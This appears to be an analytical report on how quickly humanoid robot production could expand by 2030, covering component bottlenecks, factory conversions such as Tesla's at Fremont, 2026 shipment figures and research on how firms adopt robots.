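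Cycloidal reducers come mainly from Japan, where Nabtesco supplies nearly 60% of the gearboxes in medium and large industrial robots, according to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*. The company made its first in 1980, and nearly every order differs from the last. New companies can catch up, but have done so slowly. SemiAnalysis says Leaderdrive was founded in 2003 and took 14 years to make its first 100,000 strain wave reducers.

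Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a demand shock. With a demand shock, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, because reducer factories don't need clean rooms and Chinese firms are willing to invest heavily for low profits. Over three years, that is 2.2- to 3.1-fold growth a year. TSMC's capacity for packaging AI chips grew 2.6-fold in its best year and then slowed, so the lower half of that range is easier to believe. For comparison, Leaderdrive's total revenue grew 39% in the year to mid-2026, although it would surely have grown faster with millions of humanoids on order.

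### Roller screws

A planetary roller screw has a threaded shaft with several smaller threaded rollers around it, inside a nut. As the shaft turns, the rollers circle it and push the nut along. Many threads share the load, so a short, thin screw can push very hard, which suits a robot's knee or ankle. *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws*, by the German machine-tool maker EMAG, describes how manufacturers start with a hardened steel blank and grind the thread to its final shape.

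Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues (2026) say in the German study, *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain*, that screw makers can expand only as fast as they can get high-precision grinding machines. McKinsey considers roller screws a more acute risk than strain wave reducers because few firms make them, delivery is slow and few other parts can replace them.

Chinese suppliers are trying to expand anyway. Kommersant's *Китай запустил первый в мире завод по производству суставов для роботов* reports that Shuanglin can make 100,000 roller screws a year and plans to make a million. If a humanoid used ten, the extra 900,000 screws would be enough for another 90,000 humanoids a year, so meeting a demand shock would take dozens of expansions that size. Designers can also avoid roller screws by using only rotating joints, though this makes the robot somewhat weaker or heavier.

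### Checking one company's expansion

Parts makers' announcements can make the industry look much more ready than it is. EYOU, a Shanghai company, makes complete actuators, which it sells as joints, and its sales and plans have changed quickly.

| Date | Joints | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 95,000 | Sales in the year |
| January 2026 | 100,000 a year, rising to 300,000 | Capacity of a new automated line |
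| March 2026 | 400,000 in 2026 and 1 million in 2027 | Founder's targets |
| August 2026 | 1.5 million | Orders in hand |
| August 2026 | Over 1 million in 2026 | Brand director's forecast |

The capacity figures come from *Fully Automated Robot Joint Line Goes Live in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026). *Crossing the Million-Unit Mark, Zeroing in on a 0.01% Yield Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that the line finishes a joint every 70 seconds. At that speed, it would make about 100,000 joints a year on one daily shift (2,000 hours), 300,000 on three shifts, and 450,000 running nonstop. To ship a million joints in 2026, EYOU would have needed more than two such lines running nonstop since January, or a lot of manual assembly.

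Demand is probably high enough. Gasgoo's *Eyou Robot Technology Raises Over 200 Million Yuan with 1.5 Million Orders* (2026) reports 1.5 million orders, and China's industry ministry expects the country to make over 100,000 humanoids in 2026. UDN's *麗清強攻機器人 報捷* (2026) gives 26 large joints per robot, so 100,000 humanoids would need 2.6 million. But customers may take years to collect their orders. HKEX's *Industry Overview*, a draft prospectus, forecasts that Chinese sales of such joints will grow by only about 61% in 2026, to 1.9 billion yuan. If EYOU sold a million joints and took half of that market, its joints would cost an average of 950 yuan each.

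The March target of 400,000 therefore seems more realistic for 2026 than a million, though it would still be a fourfold increase in one year. EYOU has been moving capacity towards planetary joints for small, cheap robots. Production of these joints is easier to expand than production of the precise joints that factories need, and joint assembly is quicker to expand than grinding the gears inside. A million joints would be enough for only about 38,000 humanoids, and 10 million humanoids would need 260 million joints.

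Joint quality matters more as production rises. EYOU's founder, Sun Zeju, says that hand assembly produces about one faulty joint in 1,000 at best, and he is aiming for one in 10,000 with the automated line. With 26 joints per robot, a fault rate of one in 1,000 would affect about 2.6% of robots, or 260,000 out of 10 million. A rate of one in 10,000 would affect about 26,000.

Replacing worn-out joints would also use up supply. Sebastian Reitelshöfer, a robotics researcher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, says that important parts in some Chinese models could wear out within weeks under heavy loads. If 5 million robots were working and each needed a quarter of its joints replaced every year, repairs would take as many joints as building 1.25 million new robots.

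### Rare-earth magnets

Nearly all of a humanoid's motors contain permanent magnets, which let a small motor produce a lot of torque. The strongest are made of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. Refiners separate the neodymium from the ore and turn it into metal. Magnet makers then melt it with the iron and boron, grind the alloy to a fine powder, press the powder in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, and heat it until it fuses. Finally, they cut, coat and magnetise it. SemiAnalysis counts about twelve complex steps in all.

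China does about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of the processing and magnet making, according to McKinsey. SemiAnalysis has heard that China can make 250,000 to 275,000 tons of rare-earth magnets a year and may double that within five years. If a humanoid needs 3 kg of magnets, 10 million humanoids would need 30,000 tons, or about 12% of that capacity. So a robot boom probably wouldn't cause a worldwide magnet shortage, and the risk is instead that China might not sell its magnets.

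Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when a motor gets hot. In October 2025 China announced wider controls that also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, then suspended them for a year after talks with the United States. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs only until 10 January 2027. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) gives the same date for the end of the two countries' trade truce. The suspension never covered the April licence requirement, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

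These controls have already affected humanoids, since Musk has said a magnet shortage held back production of Optimus. A company could stockpile enough magnets for a small production run, because 100,000 robots would need only about 300 tons. It couldn't easily stockpile enough for millions of robots, and new supply outside China is slow to arrive. The American company MP Materials went from construction to early production in a few years, but SemiAnalysis expects high-volume capacity to take 5 to 10 years.

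### Where the other parts come from

The United States depends on other countries for most of the mechanical parts as well. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the same robot arm cost about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, and that even parts labelled as American relied heavily on Chinese components and materials. Unitree's G1 humanoid, by contrast, contains no American components.

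World Journal's *這項關鍵零組件供應不足 有礙美國在人形機器人競賽贏過中國* describes the American shortage of actuators. The country can mass-produce them for cars and aircraft, but few of these suit a humanoid. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks American companies would make far fewer actuators than Chinese suppliers even if they converted old factories. They would still need magnets from China and some gears from Japan.

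The research firm TrendForce, in a release on GlobeNewswire (2026), rates Japan highest for gears and other moving parts and Germany highest for encoders. It also rates South Korea as strong in batteries and the United States as well ahead in AI chips. China has the broadest range of strengths. In Shenzhen, the humanoid maker EngineAI can buy about 80% of its core components within 10 kilometres, so its engineers can try a new part within days.

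A demand shock would therefore raise production fastest in China. An American company that could buy Chinese parts might be limited mainly by how long it takes to build a factory. If trade stopped, it would first have to help create several supply industries, so the world totals in Denain and Rivière's count are a poor guide to how many robots it could build.

### Car suppliers that now make robot parts

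Suppliers have begun some of the conversion that Shulman and Todd imagined. Zhang Guibing, who runs the robotics unit of the Chinese carmaker Chery, told Global Times that roughly 70% of the car industry's capabilities can transfer to robots. A firm in Wuxi that forges car parts now makes housings for EYOU's joints. A Taiwanese maker of car electronics has started to supply control units for the joints in robots from Agibot, a leading Chinese humanoid maker, though so far in small quantities.

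In Europe, Schaeffler has sold complete robot joints since April 2026 and has agreements with several humanoid makers. Bosch plans to build humanoids for the British start-up Humanoid from August 2027, with a first run of a few hundred robots. It will build them at a plant in Bühl, in south-west Germany, whose 2,700 workers mostly make window lifters and small motors for cars.

These firms have a reason to look for new work. Schaeffler lost €424 million in 2025, and its workforce shrank by 1,841 in the first half of 2026. Weak car sales leave them with skilled workers and idle machines, but less money to risk on a market that might not appear. McKinsey says suppliers are waiting for orders they can predict several years ahead and for stable designs. The American company Apptronik alone has designed about 80 actuators for its humanoid. A supplier can't spread the cost of a large automated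 line over 80 small orders, so agreeing on a few standard joints might speed up expansion as much as any new machine.

### How long factories take and how much space they need

Robot makers could get assembly plants faster than parts. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. Denain and Rivière put the likely time to build a new robot factory in China at 6 to 9 months if cost is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, so refitting an old one saves far more time there. Manufacturers can refit an American car plant in 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles.

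Ford's plant still made cars afterwards, and its suppliers already had most of the parts. The wartime engine plants, which had to wait for special machinery, took about 23 months. A refit of 6 to 10 months is therefore reasonable for humanoid assembly plants, but too short for a plant that must start making reducers.

The space needed is easier to estimate. Agility's RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume it could really make 60% of that, or 6,000, which is about 0.09 humanoids per square foot. Car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot. At 0.09, a production rate of 10 million humanoids a year would need

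10,000,000 / 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet,

about the area of 20 plants like Tesla's in Texas.

The figure for RoboFab is based on a target of 6,000 robots a year, which would require the plant to become 12 to 40 times as productive as it was when Denain and Rivière wrote. The similarity to car plants makes the estimate more believable, since a humanoid is much smaller than a car and shouldn't need more room to assemble.

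Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the 20 plants and that 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them may be too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, the 20 plants would need nearly 800,000. Larger plants with more automation would need fewer, but the estimate also leaves out the workers who make the parts. A country with a large car industry could train hundreds of thousands of people, though doing so in a year would be harder.

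### What converting every car plant would give

Todd's estimate that converted car plants could make about a billion robots a year is based on weight. The same figures give an estimate based on floor space that is roughly a tenth as large. At 0.1 cars per square foot, the 90 million cars made each year need about 900 million square feet. At 0.09 humanoids per square foot, that space could produce about 80 million humanoids a year.

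The two results differ because one is based on weight and the other on floor space. Todd assumes that a plant could produce half as much weight in robots as it did in cars, so the capacity for one car would make about nine humanoids. The floor-space method gives 0.9. Assembly work depends more on the number of parts and joints than on their weight, and a humanoid has dozens of motorised joints to fit, wire and test, which favours the lower figure. But RoboFab is an early factory, and companies could probably fit more production into the same space once the design was settled. A range of 80 million to a few hundred million humanoids seems reasonable for assembly alone.

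The supply of parts would limit production long before car-plant space did. At 22 reducers each, 80 million humanoids a year would need about 1.8 billion reducers, over 100 times present output even by Denain and Rivière's generous count of that output. Assembling 10 million humanoids a year would take only about an eighth of the world's car-plant space. For the first several years, then, it makes little difference whether the world's car plants have room to build a hundred million robots a year or a billion.

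### The estimate for the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière apply these limits to their scenario of a demand shock at the end of 2027. Industry would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding reducer plants, which leaves about two years of rapid growth. The table gives their estimates of the annual production rate by the end of 2030 and the average growth each would require.

| Humanoids a year | Their judgement | Average growth per year from 200,000 |
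|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | 2.0- to 2.5-fold |
| 5–10 million | Plausible | 2.9- to 3.7-fold |
| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | Over 4.2-fold |

The lowest range is no higher than the 3.2 million that doubling every nine months would give without any shock. So either this range is a cautious floor or the earlier trend would itself run into a shortage of reducers. For 10 million humanoids, makers would need 60 million planetary reducers a year, 20 times present output. Pressed gears and standard joints could make that possible. Denain and Rivière think that making more than 15 million would probably require simple hands as well.

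The starting figure of 200,000 may be a little low, since China alone expects to make over 100,000 humanoids in 2026. A higher starting figure would help with assembly more than with reducers, because the same factories would still have to expand to supply the extra millions.

The estimate could be too low because it leaves out help from superintelligent AI and robots that build other robots, though such robots could do little until several hundred thousand capable ones were at work. It also treats the world as a single market, so a Chinese export ban could leave total production high while American production stalled. The ceilings cover parts but not the machine tools that make them. If grinding-machine makers also had to build new factories before they could supply reducer plants, much of the growth expected in 2029 and 2030 would come a year or two later.

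## What has happened so far in robot factories and sales

Tesla built the first humanoid robots on a new line at its plant in Fremont, California, less than six months after it built the last car on the line it replaced. Worldwide, makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, over twice as many as most counts give for all of 2025. Few of those robots do manual work in factories or warehouses yet.

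### Tesla's conversion at Fremont

Tesla had built the Model S at Fremont since 2012 and the Model X since 2015. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced in January 2026 that production of both cars would end, and the last ones left the line in early May, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Tesla then dismantled the line in 46 days (ClubAlfa, 2026). In July, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed Optimus at Fremont as under construction. On 21 October, the company announced that it had started Optimus production on its "high-volume lines" there.

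That is about five and a half months after the last car, slightly faster than the 6 to 10 months that refitting an American car plant usually takes. But Tesla had a head start, because it announced the change four months before it stopped making the cars and already had a pilot line for Optimus at the same plant. It also moved workers and engineers over from the two old models, and dozens more from the Model Y.

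Tesla gave up few car sales to do this. In 2025 it put the old line's capacity at 100,000 cars a year. In the four quarters to March 2026, it made about 50,500 of its less popular vehicles. That total includes the Cybertruck pickup as well as the old line's cars, so the line ran at no more than half its capacity. If demand for robots rose sharply, carmakers would have to convert lines whose cars were selling well, and they might hesitate for longer.

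Musk wants the Fremont line to make a million robots a year, which is ten for every car the old line could have made. That is close to the roughly nine robots per car implied by Todd's estimate from weight, and far above the 0.9 implied by the estimate from floor space. Tesla's next target, 1,000 robots a week, would be about 0.5 robots per car.

### Which line made which robots

The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, published in September and based on sources inside the programme, reported that Tesla made a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. It also reported that managers wanted an automated line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026, and eventually about 20,000. These are the best-known production figures, and Lambert (2026) summarises them in *Tesla ramps Optimus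 to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*.

Tesla's own reports suggest that some of these robots were not made on the converted car line, although news reports often treat them all as its products. The spring robots must have been built elsewhere, because Tesla spent that quarter finishing the last cars and taking the old line apart. In July it expected to start production on the new lines "soon". In October it described the robots from those lines as "the first production-quality bots we've built", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reproduces.

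The August robots were therefore pilot-line machines, trial units from the new equipment or, most likely, a mixture, since The Information also described trouble with automated machinery. Counting them all as output of the converted line would suggest that a carmaker can switch to making hundreds of humanoids a week in three months, which is too optimistic.

The October report listed Fremont as in "early ramp" and gave neither a number of robots nor a price. A second Optimus factory, in Texas, was still under construction. At Tesla's annual meeting in December, Musk said he expected a useful robot made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). That would be roughly 18 months after the last car. American car plants that converted to aircraft engines in the 1940s took about 23 months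 to reach full production, so Tesla doesn't expect to be much faster, even with a pilot line and months of warning.

### Hands, suppliers and software

In a call with investors, transcribed by AllMind AI, Musk said Optimus would be harder to scale up than any product Tesla had made, because every part was new. When Tesla began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and window glass from existing suppliers. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain", he said, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself.

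A carmaker's usual suppliers were of little help, which is evidence against a quick conversion of the whole car industry. The next company might have an easier time, because suppliers such as Schaeffler now sell complete robot joints.

The hands cause the most trouble in making Tesla's Optimus robots. KultureGeek's *Tesla produit des centaines de robots Optimus par semaine* reports that the hands and forearms contain more than 100 small parts, including screws, that workers still fit by hand. The automated equipment has trouble aligning some parts precisely, so Tesla can't run the line as fast as it planned, and some new robots need repairs as soon as they are finished. Suppliers also have trouble maintaining quality at higher volumes.

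Fitting parts by hand wouldn't be enough to stop Tesla. If each robot had 100 such parts and each part took 30 seconds to fit, making 20,000 robots a week would need about 420 full-time workers, a small number for a car plant. Misaligned parts are a worse problem, because they leave finished robots waiting for repairs, and adding workers or machines to a faulty process produces more defective hands. General AI might find the causes sooner, but someone would still have to redesign the parts and replace the tooling.

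The touch sensors in the hands also fail. Tesla has designed a glove that contains the sensors, so an owner can replace the glove without replacing the hand. It intends the glove for a version due in 2027. This is a sensible way to deal with wear, though each glove would add to maintenance costs.

Optimus performs well on tasks it has trained for, but small changes can make it fail, according to Infobae's *Tesla ya fabrica cientos de Optimus a la semana* (2026). When moving boxes, for example, it has to cope with different weights, fallen objects and obstacles. Fairly simple new tasks can take several days of training. Tesla is trying to teach the robot basic movements, such as gripping, lifting and walking, that it can combine in situations it hasn't practised.

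TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026) puts Tesla's training data at more than 500,000 hours, five times what Xiaomi used for its robot model. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since some of Tesla's data comes from employees who wore motion-sensor suits while they worked. Some employees refused because they thought they were training their replacements, and Tesla shifted more of the data collection to dedicated teams. If a misplaced box still confuses a robot trained on this much data, the main problem is probably not the amount of data.

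Most of the new robots stay inside Tesla for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories do specific tasks in supervised areas. When Tesla first places robots outside the company, it plans to lease them to warehouses that resemble its own plants, so that it can take the robots back for mechanical improvements.

### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

UBTECH, a Chinese humanoid maker, started production at a dedicated factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the plant covers 14,000 square metres, has the capacity to make 10,000 humanoids a year and produces one robot every ten minutes.

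These figures agree if the plant works a single shift. At six robots an hour, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour days. Three shifts (6,000 hours a year) would produce 36,000. Global Times reports that each robot is tested for more than four hours, so at full speed at least 24 would be in testing at any time. The plant's automated store holds 112 robots, a little over two shifts' output, so UBTECH would have to ship them almost as fast as it made them.

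UBTECH's plant also provides a check on how much space humanoid assembly needs. At 10,000 robots a year in about 151,000 square feet, it would make 0.07 robots per square foot per year, close to the 0.09 that Denain and Rivière derived from Agility's plant. With three shifts, it would reach 0.24, and factories like it could assemble 10 million humanoids a year in about 42 million square feet, well under half the area in Denain and Rivière's estimate. But these figures rest on UBTECH's plans for a plant that has only just opened, and Agility's output was far below its own target.

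UBTECH describes the plant as "robots building robots". Its humanoids there do warehouse work, loading and unloading pallets and carrying materials. In final assembly, the plant uses robotic arms designed to work next to people, machines that help workers lift heavy parts, driverless carts and rotating worktables. The warehouse work is useful practice, but it is very far from the feedback that Forethought describes, which would require robots to do much of the assembly and also work in the plants that make reducers, motors and screws.

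### Agibot and the 2026 shipments

Agibot, based in Shanghai, is the largest maker by shipments. It had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times (2026). Its revenue in the first half of the year was close to 2 billion yuan, nearly twice its revenue for all of 2025. If all of that came from the 9,700 humanoids it shipped, they sold for an average of about 206,000 yuan, or roughly $30,000.

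Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, with more than 97% from Chinese companies (WAM, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 for the same period (The Standard, 2026). It then counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total to more than 38,000. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, gives each maker's share of third-quarter shipments and describes the customers. The third-quarter numbers below are those shares multiplied by 16,000.

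| Maker | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agibot | 9,700 | about 4,600 | Guiding and entertaining visitors, some factory work |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | about 4,200 | Research, teaching, entertainment |
| UBTECH | under 1,300 | about 3,200 | Reception and exhibitions, car and electronics factories |
| Booster Robotics | – | about 850 | Software development, teaching, robot contests |
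| Galbot | – | about 800 | Shops and pharmacies |

Agibot's third-quarter shipments were roughly flat compared with its average of 4,850 a quarter in the first half. Most of the third quarter's growth came from UBTECH and smaller makers. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000 robots, or about 3.4 times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025. That implies a doubling time of just under seven months, slightly longer than the six-month trend of earlier years.

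Shipment figures leave out robots that makers keep. Tesla is missing from the top five because almost none of its robots went to customers. If it had built 300 robots a week throughout the third quarter, it would have made 3,900, more than UBTECH shipped.

### Why China's ministry counts twice as many

China's industry ministry counted more than 40,000 humanoids produced in the country in the first half of 2026, nearly twice Counterpoint's figure for worldwide shipments. The most likely explanation is that the ministry includes small robots that the research firms leave out.

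UBTECH's accounts show how large this difference can be. The company reported selling 16,123 humanoids in the first half, but only 921 of them were full-size. Counterpoint ranked UBTECH fourth, behind Galbot, and its shares for the top five imply that it counted fewer than 1,300 UBTECH robots, so it must have excluded nearly all of the small ones. Adding just those 15,000 or so robots raises Counterpoint's total from 22,000 to about 37,000. The remaining gap is easy to explain, because China has more than 140 humanoid makers and a count of production also includes robots still in stock or in the makers' own laboratories.

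The ministry expects over 100,000 humanoids in 2026, probably counted just as broadly. Small classroom robots can use cheap joints, so a total that includes them is weak evidence that suppliers could provide precision reducers for 100,000 machines that lift boxes.

### Who buys humanoids and what they do

Service work in public places provided most of the growth in the third quarter. Agibot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong group's theme parks by the end of 2026. UBTECH has a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions, where looking human matters more than lifting strength. Galbot runs small unstaffed shops, and its pharmacies with the delivery company Meituan have moved from trials to daily operation.

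Shops are a harder test for robots than theme parks. Galbot's pharmacy robots have to find the right product among many, at any hour, and customers notice when they fail. This work is similar to warehouse picking, so the results will be better evidence about manual work than any from theme parks.

Factories and warehouses are mostly still running trials. Agibot's robots load machines and do some assembly at two Chinese manufacturers, and UBTECH's Walker S robots work mainly in car and electronics plants. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint expects clearer growth in logistics, consumer electronics and car parts in the first half of 2027.

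Smart Analytics Global reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half, up from about 50% a year earlier. That is compatible with Unitree, one of the two largest makers, selling mainly to researchers, teachers and entertainers, often a few robots at a time. Unitree shipped 5,900 of the 19,100 robots in that count, or 31%. If nearly all of those were for research, teaching and entertainment, and nearly all the others were for industrial and commercial uses, those uses would make up about 69% of shipments.

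"Commercial" use also includes robots that greet visitors at a theme park or dance at a shop opening, which don't replace warehouse workers. The 70% figure shows that more buyers are businesses, which is progress, but it doesn't measure how many robots do manual work.

Reports about Toyota exaggerate factory demand much more. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) and other articles say Toyota will introduce 400,000 humanoids at its plants worldwide. Most of the robots in Toyota's plan would be conventional. Four hundred thousand humanoids would be more than ten times what all makers shipped in nine months, while the world's factories already install over 600,000 industrial robots a year.

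### How far production is ahead of useful work

UBTECH's new plant can make 10,000 large humanoids a year on one shift, but the company sold only 921 full-size robots in the first half of 2026. It has raised its forecast for the Walker S to 5,000 for the year, so it would have to sell more than 4,000 in the second half. Those 5,000 would be about 9% of the 54,000 robots that makers seem likely to ship.

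Price may be one reason factories buy so few. UBTECH earned 590 million yuan from the 921 robots, or about 640,000 yuan ($94,000) each, though this may include software and installation. At that price, in the less favourable case above, a robot costs about $51 to do the work a person does in an hour, compared with $24.50 for a $30,000 robot. Few Chinese factories pay workers anywhere near $51 an hour, so most of these purchases make sense only as experiments or as preparation for better robots.

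Unitree's finances also don't look like those of a company facing a sudden surge in demand. Global Times (2026) reports that its revenue rose 56% in the first nine months of 2026, while its profit before one-off items fell 19%. That profit dropped from about 37% of revenue to 19%. Some of the fall came from Unitree's choice to nearly triple its research spending to develop AI models, but it also tripled its spending on sales. Nvidia's margins rose sharply after ChatGPT because buyers were competing for chips, whereas Unitree is spending more to find each buyer.

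Wear is another reason to doubt that the robots are ready for full-time work. According to DIGITIMES (2025), Tesla had trouble that year with overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and weak batteries, and postponed buying more parts until it had revised the design. The failing touch sensors show that the current design still has durability problems. Tesla intends to sell a different version from the one it is building now, and that version will have to pass stricter durability and reliability tests. Leasing the early robots is a reasonable precaution because Tesla doesn't yet know how long they will last.

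This suggests that makers can already build several times as many full-size humanoids as customers want for manual work. Interact Analysis found that about a tenth of 2025's production was in real-world use. The share is probably higher in 2026 because of the theme parks and shops, but most of the increase is in work that needs little strength or dexterity.

If AI suddenly improved, this overcapacity would help robot makers raise output quickly. UBTECH could go from 10,000 to 36,000 robots a year by adding shifts, without a new building, if it could get the parts. Companies could also put better software on tens of thousands of existing robots within days. Chipmakers had similar spare capacity when ChatGPT came out, which helped them expand quickly at first. But the spare capacity for humanoids is mostly in assembly, and precision parts and reliable hands would still be scarce.

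### Market forecasts and their record

Market forecasts for 2030 mostly fall between about 500,000 humanoids a year, which is Smart Analytics Global's forecast, and 750,000. Reaching that range from 54,000 in 2026 would take growth of 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year, much slower than the growth in 2026. Denain and Rivière project 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030 if there is no demand shock, which is four to six times as many.

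These forecasts, which do not assume a leap in AI, describe a market in which robots improve gradually and buyers try them in one kind of work after another. Counterpoint, for example, expects service and industrial uses to overtake entertainment, data collection and research over the next five years.

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate total shipments. In June 2026 Morgan Stanley nearly doubled its forecast of China's shipments for the year, to 50,000. Counterpoint's forecast of more than 50,000 worldwide looks safe, since only 12,000 robots would have to ship in the fourth quarter to reach it. Smart Analytics Global's forecast of 60,000 is less certain, because shipments in the second half would have to be more than twice those in the first. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 is almost certainly too high, unless it includes small robots.

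Tesla has a much worse record of meeting its targets. In January 2025 Musk predicted roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year, according to Electrek (2026). TrendForce reports that Tesla's internal goal was at least 5,000, and that it later cut this to 2,000 because of problems with the hands and arms. In late July 2025 output was still in the hundreds, according to Quartz (2025). Musk admitted in January 2026 that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, and he later declined to give a production target for 2026.

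The company missed its chief executive's prediction, and the robot hands that held it back in 2025 were still holding it back in 2026. Companies have good reasons to set ambitious targets, such as attracting investors and persuading suppliers to expand, so their targets are poor forecasts. The same caution should apply to UBTECH's target of 5,000.

Musk now aims for 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. If Tesla reaches 1,000 a week by the end of 2026, meeting that target would take 20-fold growth in a year. The fastest wartime case, American synthetic rubber, grew 4.65-fold. At that rate, Tesla would be making about 4,650 robots a week, or 240,000 a year. This is about a quarter of Musk's target, but more humanoids than Denain and Rivière assume for the whole world at that date.

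## Studies of how quickly firms take up machines they can buy

Even if factories could make millions of capable robots a year, employers would still have to decide to buy them and fit them into their work. With earlier machines, this took years. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in one of its plants in 1961. Sixty years later, only 2.3% of American companies used robots, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Companies using select technologies, by sector*. The share was 7.9% in manufacturing and 2.0% elsewhere.

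### How robots have spread so far

Large companies are far more likely than small ones to use robots. In the same 2021 survey, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics found robots at about a third of companies with 10,000 or more employees. In the EU, 5% of firms with 10 to 49 staff used robots in 2018, compared with 25% of those with 250 or more, according to Daily Sabah's *7 percent of enterprises used robots last year* (2019).

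The number of industrial robots in factories has grown steadily to five million, which IFR says is more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, also more than double the number a decade earlier, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025).

Nearly all the growth in robot installations in 2025 came from China, where they rose by 20%, or about 59,000, to 354,000. The world total rose by about the same amount. American installations grew by 12%, but Japan's fell by 19% and Germany's by 8%. Germany has 469 robots per 10,000 employees, against a world average of 152 in IFR's 2026 figures. If every country matched Germany, the world would have about 15 million industrial robots. Many employers have therefore not found these machines worth buying, despite having had decades to do so.

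### Which firms buy robots, and what happens to them

*Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses an official survey that asked more than 300,000 American firms about robots, AI and three other technologies between 2016 and 2018. Large firms and young firms were the most likely to use them. Firms with at least one of the five produced 11.4% more per worker than similar firms with none, according to ITIF's *Adoption of advanced technologies associated with higher labor productivity* (2022). That figure covers all five technologies together, and some of the gap may exist because well-run firms buy more technology.

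Most firms said the technology had not changed how many people they employed. Among robot users, about as many reported cuts as increases (U.S. Census Bureau, *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation*, 2023). In a later survey covering 2020 to 2022, 9.5% of robot users said robots had increased their workforce and 8.1% said robots had reduced it, a difference that was not statistically significant (U.S. Census Bureau, *Census Bureau’s 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption*, 2025). Firms may not like to admit to job cuts, and the surveys don't measure how large the changes were.

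*Robots and Firms* (Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, 2021) compared Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots between 1990 and 2016 with those that didn't. Firms that were already larger and more productive were more likely to adopt. Robots raised adopters' output by 20 to 25% within four years. Adopters also employed about 10% more people, while firms without robots lost jobs.

These results come from earlier robots that could do only a few fixed tasks. A robot that could do most manual jobs might well reduce employment at the firms that bought it. But the Spanish pattern could still affect demand for robots, because if early buyers take customers from their rivals, the rivals have to buy robots too or shrink.

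The effect of automation on staffing can also differ within one industry. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Tracing the impact of automation on workers and firms* cites research on nursing homes in which automation was associated with a 5.8% fall in staffing at high-end homes and a 7.6% rise at low-end ones. It also gives the usual reason large firms adopt robots first, which is that they can spread the fixed cost over more output.

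### The cost of integration

Much of the fixed cost is integration, the work of fitting a robot into a production process. Someone has to design the workstation, build a gripper and a device that presents each part in the right position, put up fences or sensors, program the robot and retrain the staff. A common rule of thumb is that an installed industrial arm costs two to four times as much as the arm itself.

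$31,000 is a reasonable price for the arm alone. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 per robot if the figure is for 2024. The other numbers in this table are invented to show how the costs add up.

| Cost | Fixed arm today | Same arm with general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | $31,000 | $31,000 |
| Gripper and parts feeders | $15,000 | $15,000 |
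| Fences, sensors and safety assessment | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Engineering and programming | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| Installation, testing and training | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $73,000 |
| Total as a multiple of the robot's price | 3.2 | 2.4 |

If the arm saves $50,000 a year after running costs, the savings would cover its price in about seven months, but covering the cost of the whole installation would take two years. A company that needs ten identical workstations can pay for most of the engineering once, so its cost per robot is not far above $73,000 even without general AI. A small workshop that needs one arm pays the full $100,000, and pays for the programming again when its product changes.

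General AI could do much of the engineering, including designing the layout, testing it in simulation and writing the control code. Project Fetch has already shown how much time an AI model can save in connecting a robot's sensors. IFR says that easier programming and integration are already lowering costs and attracting new kinds of customer. But a technician still has to stop the production line and bolt the arm to the floor, and the employer has to see the robot handle real parts for long enough to trust it.

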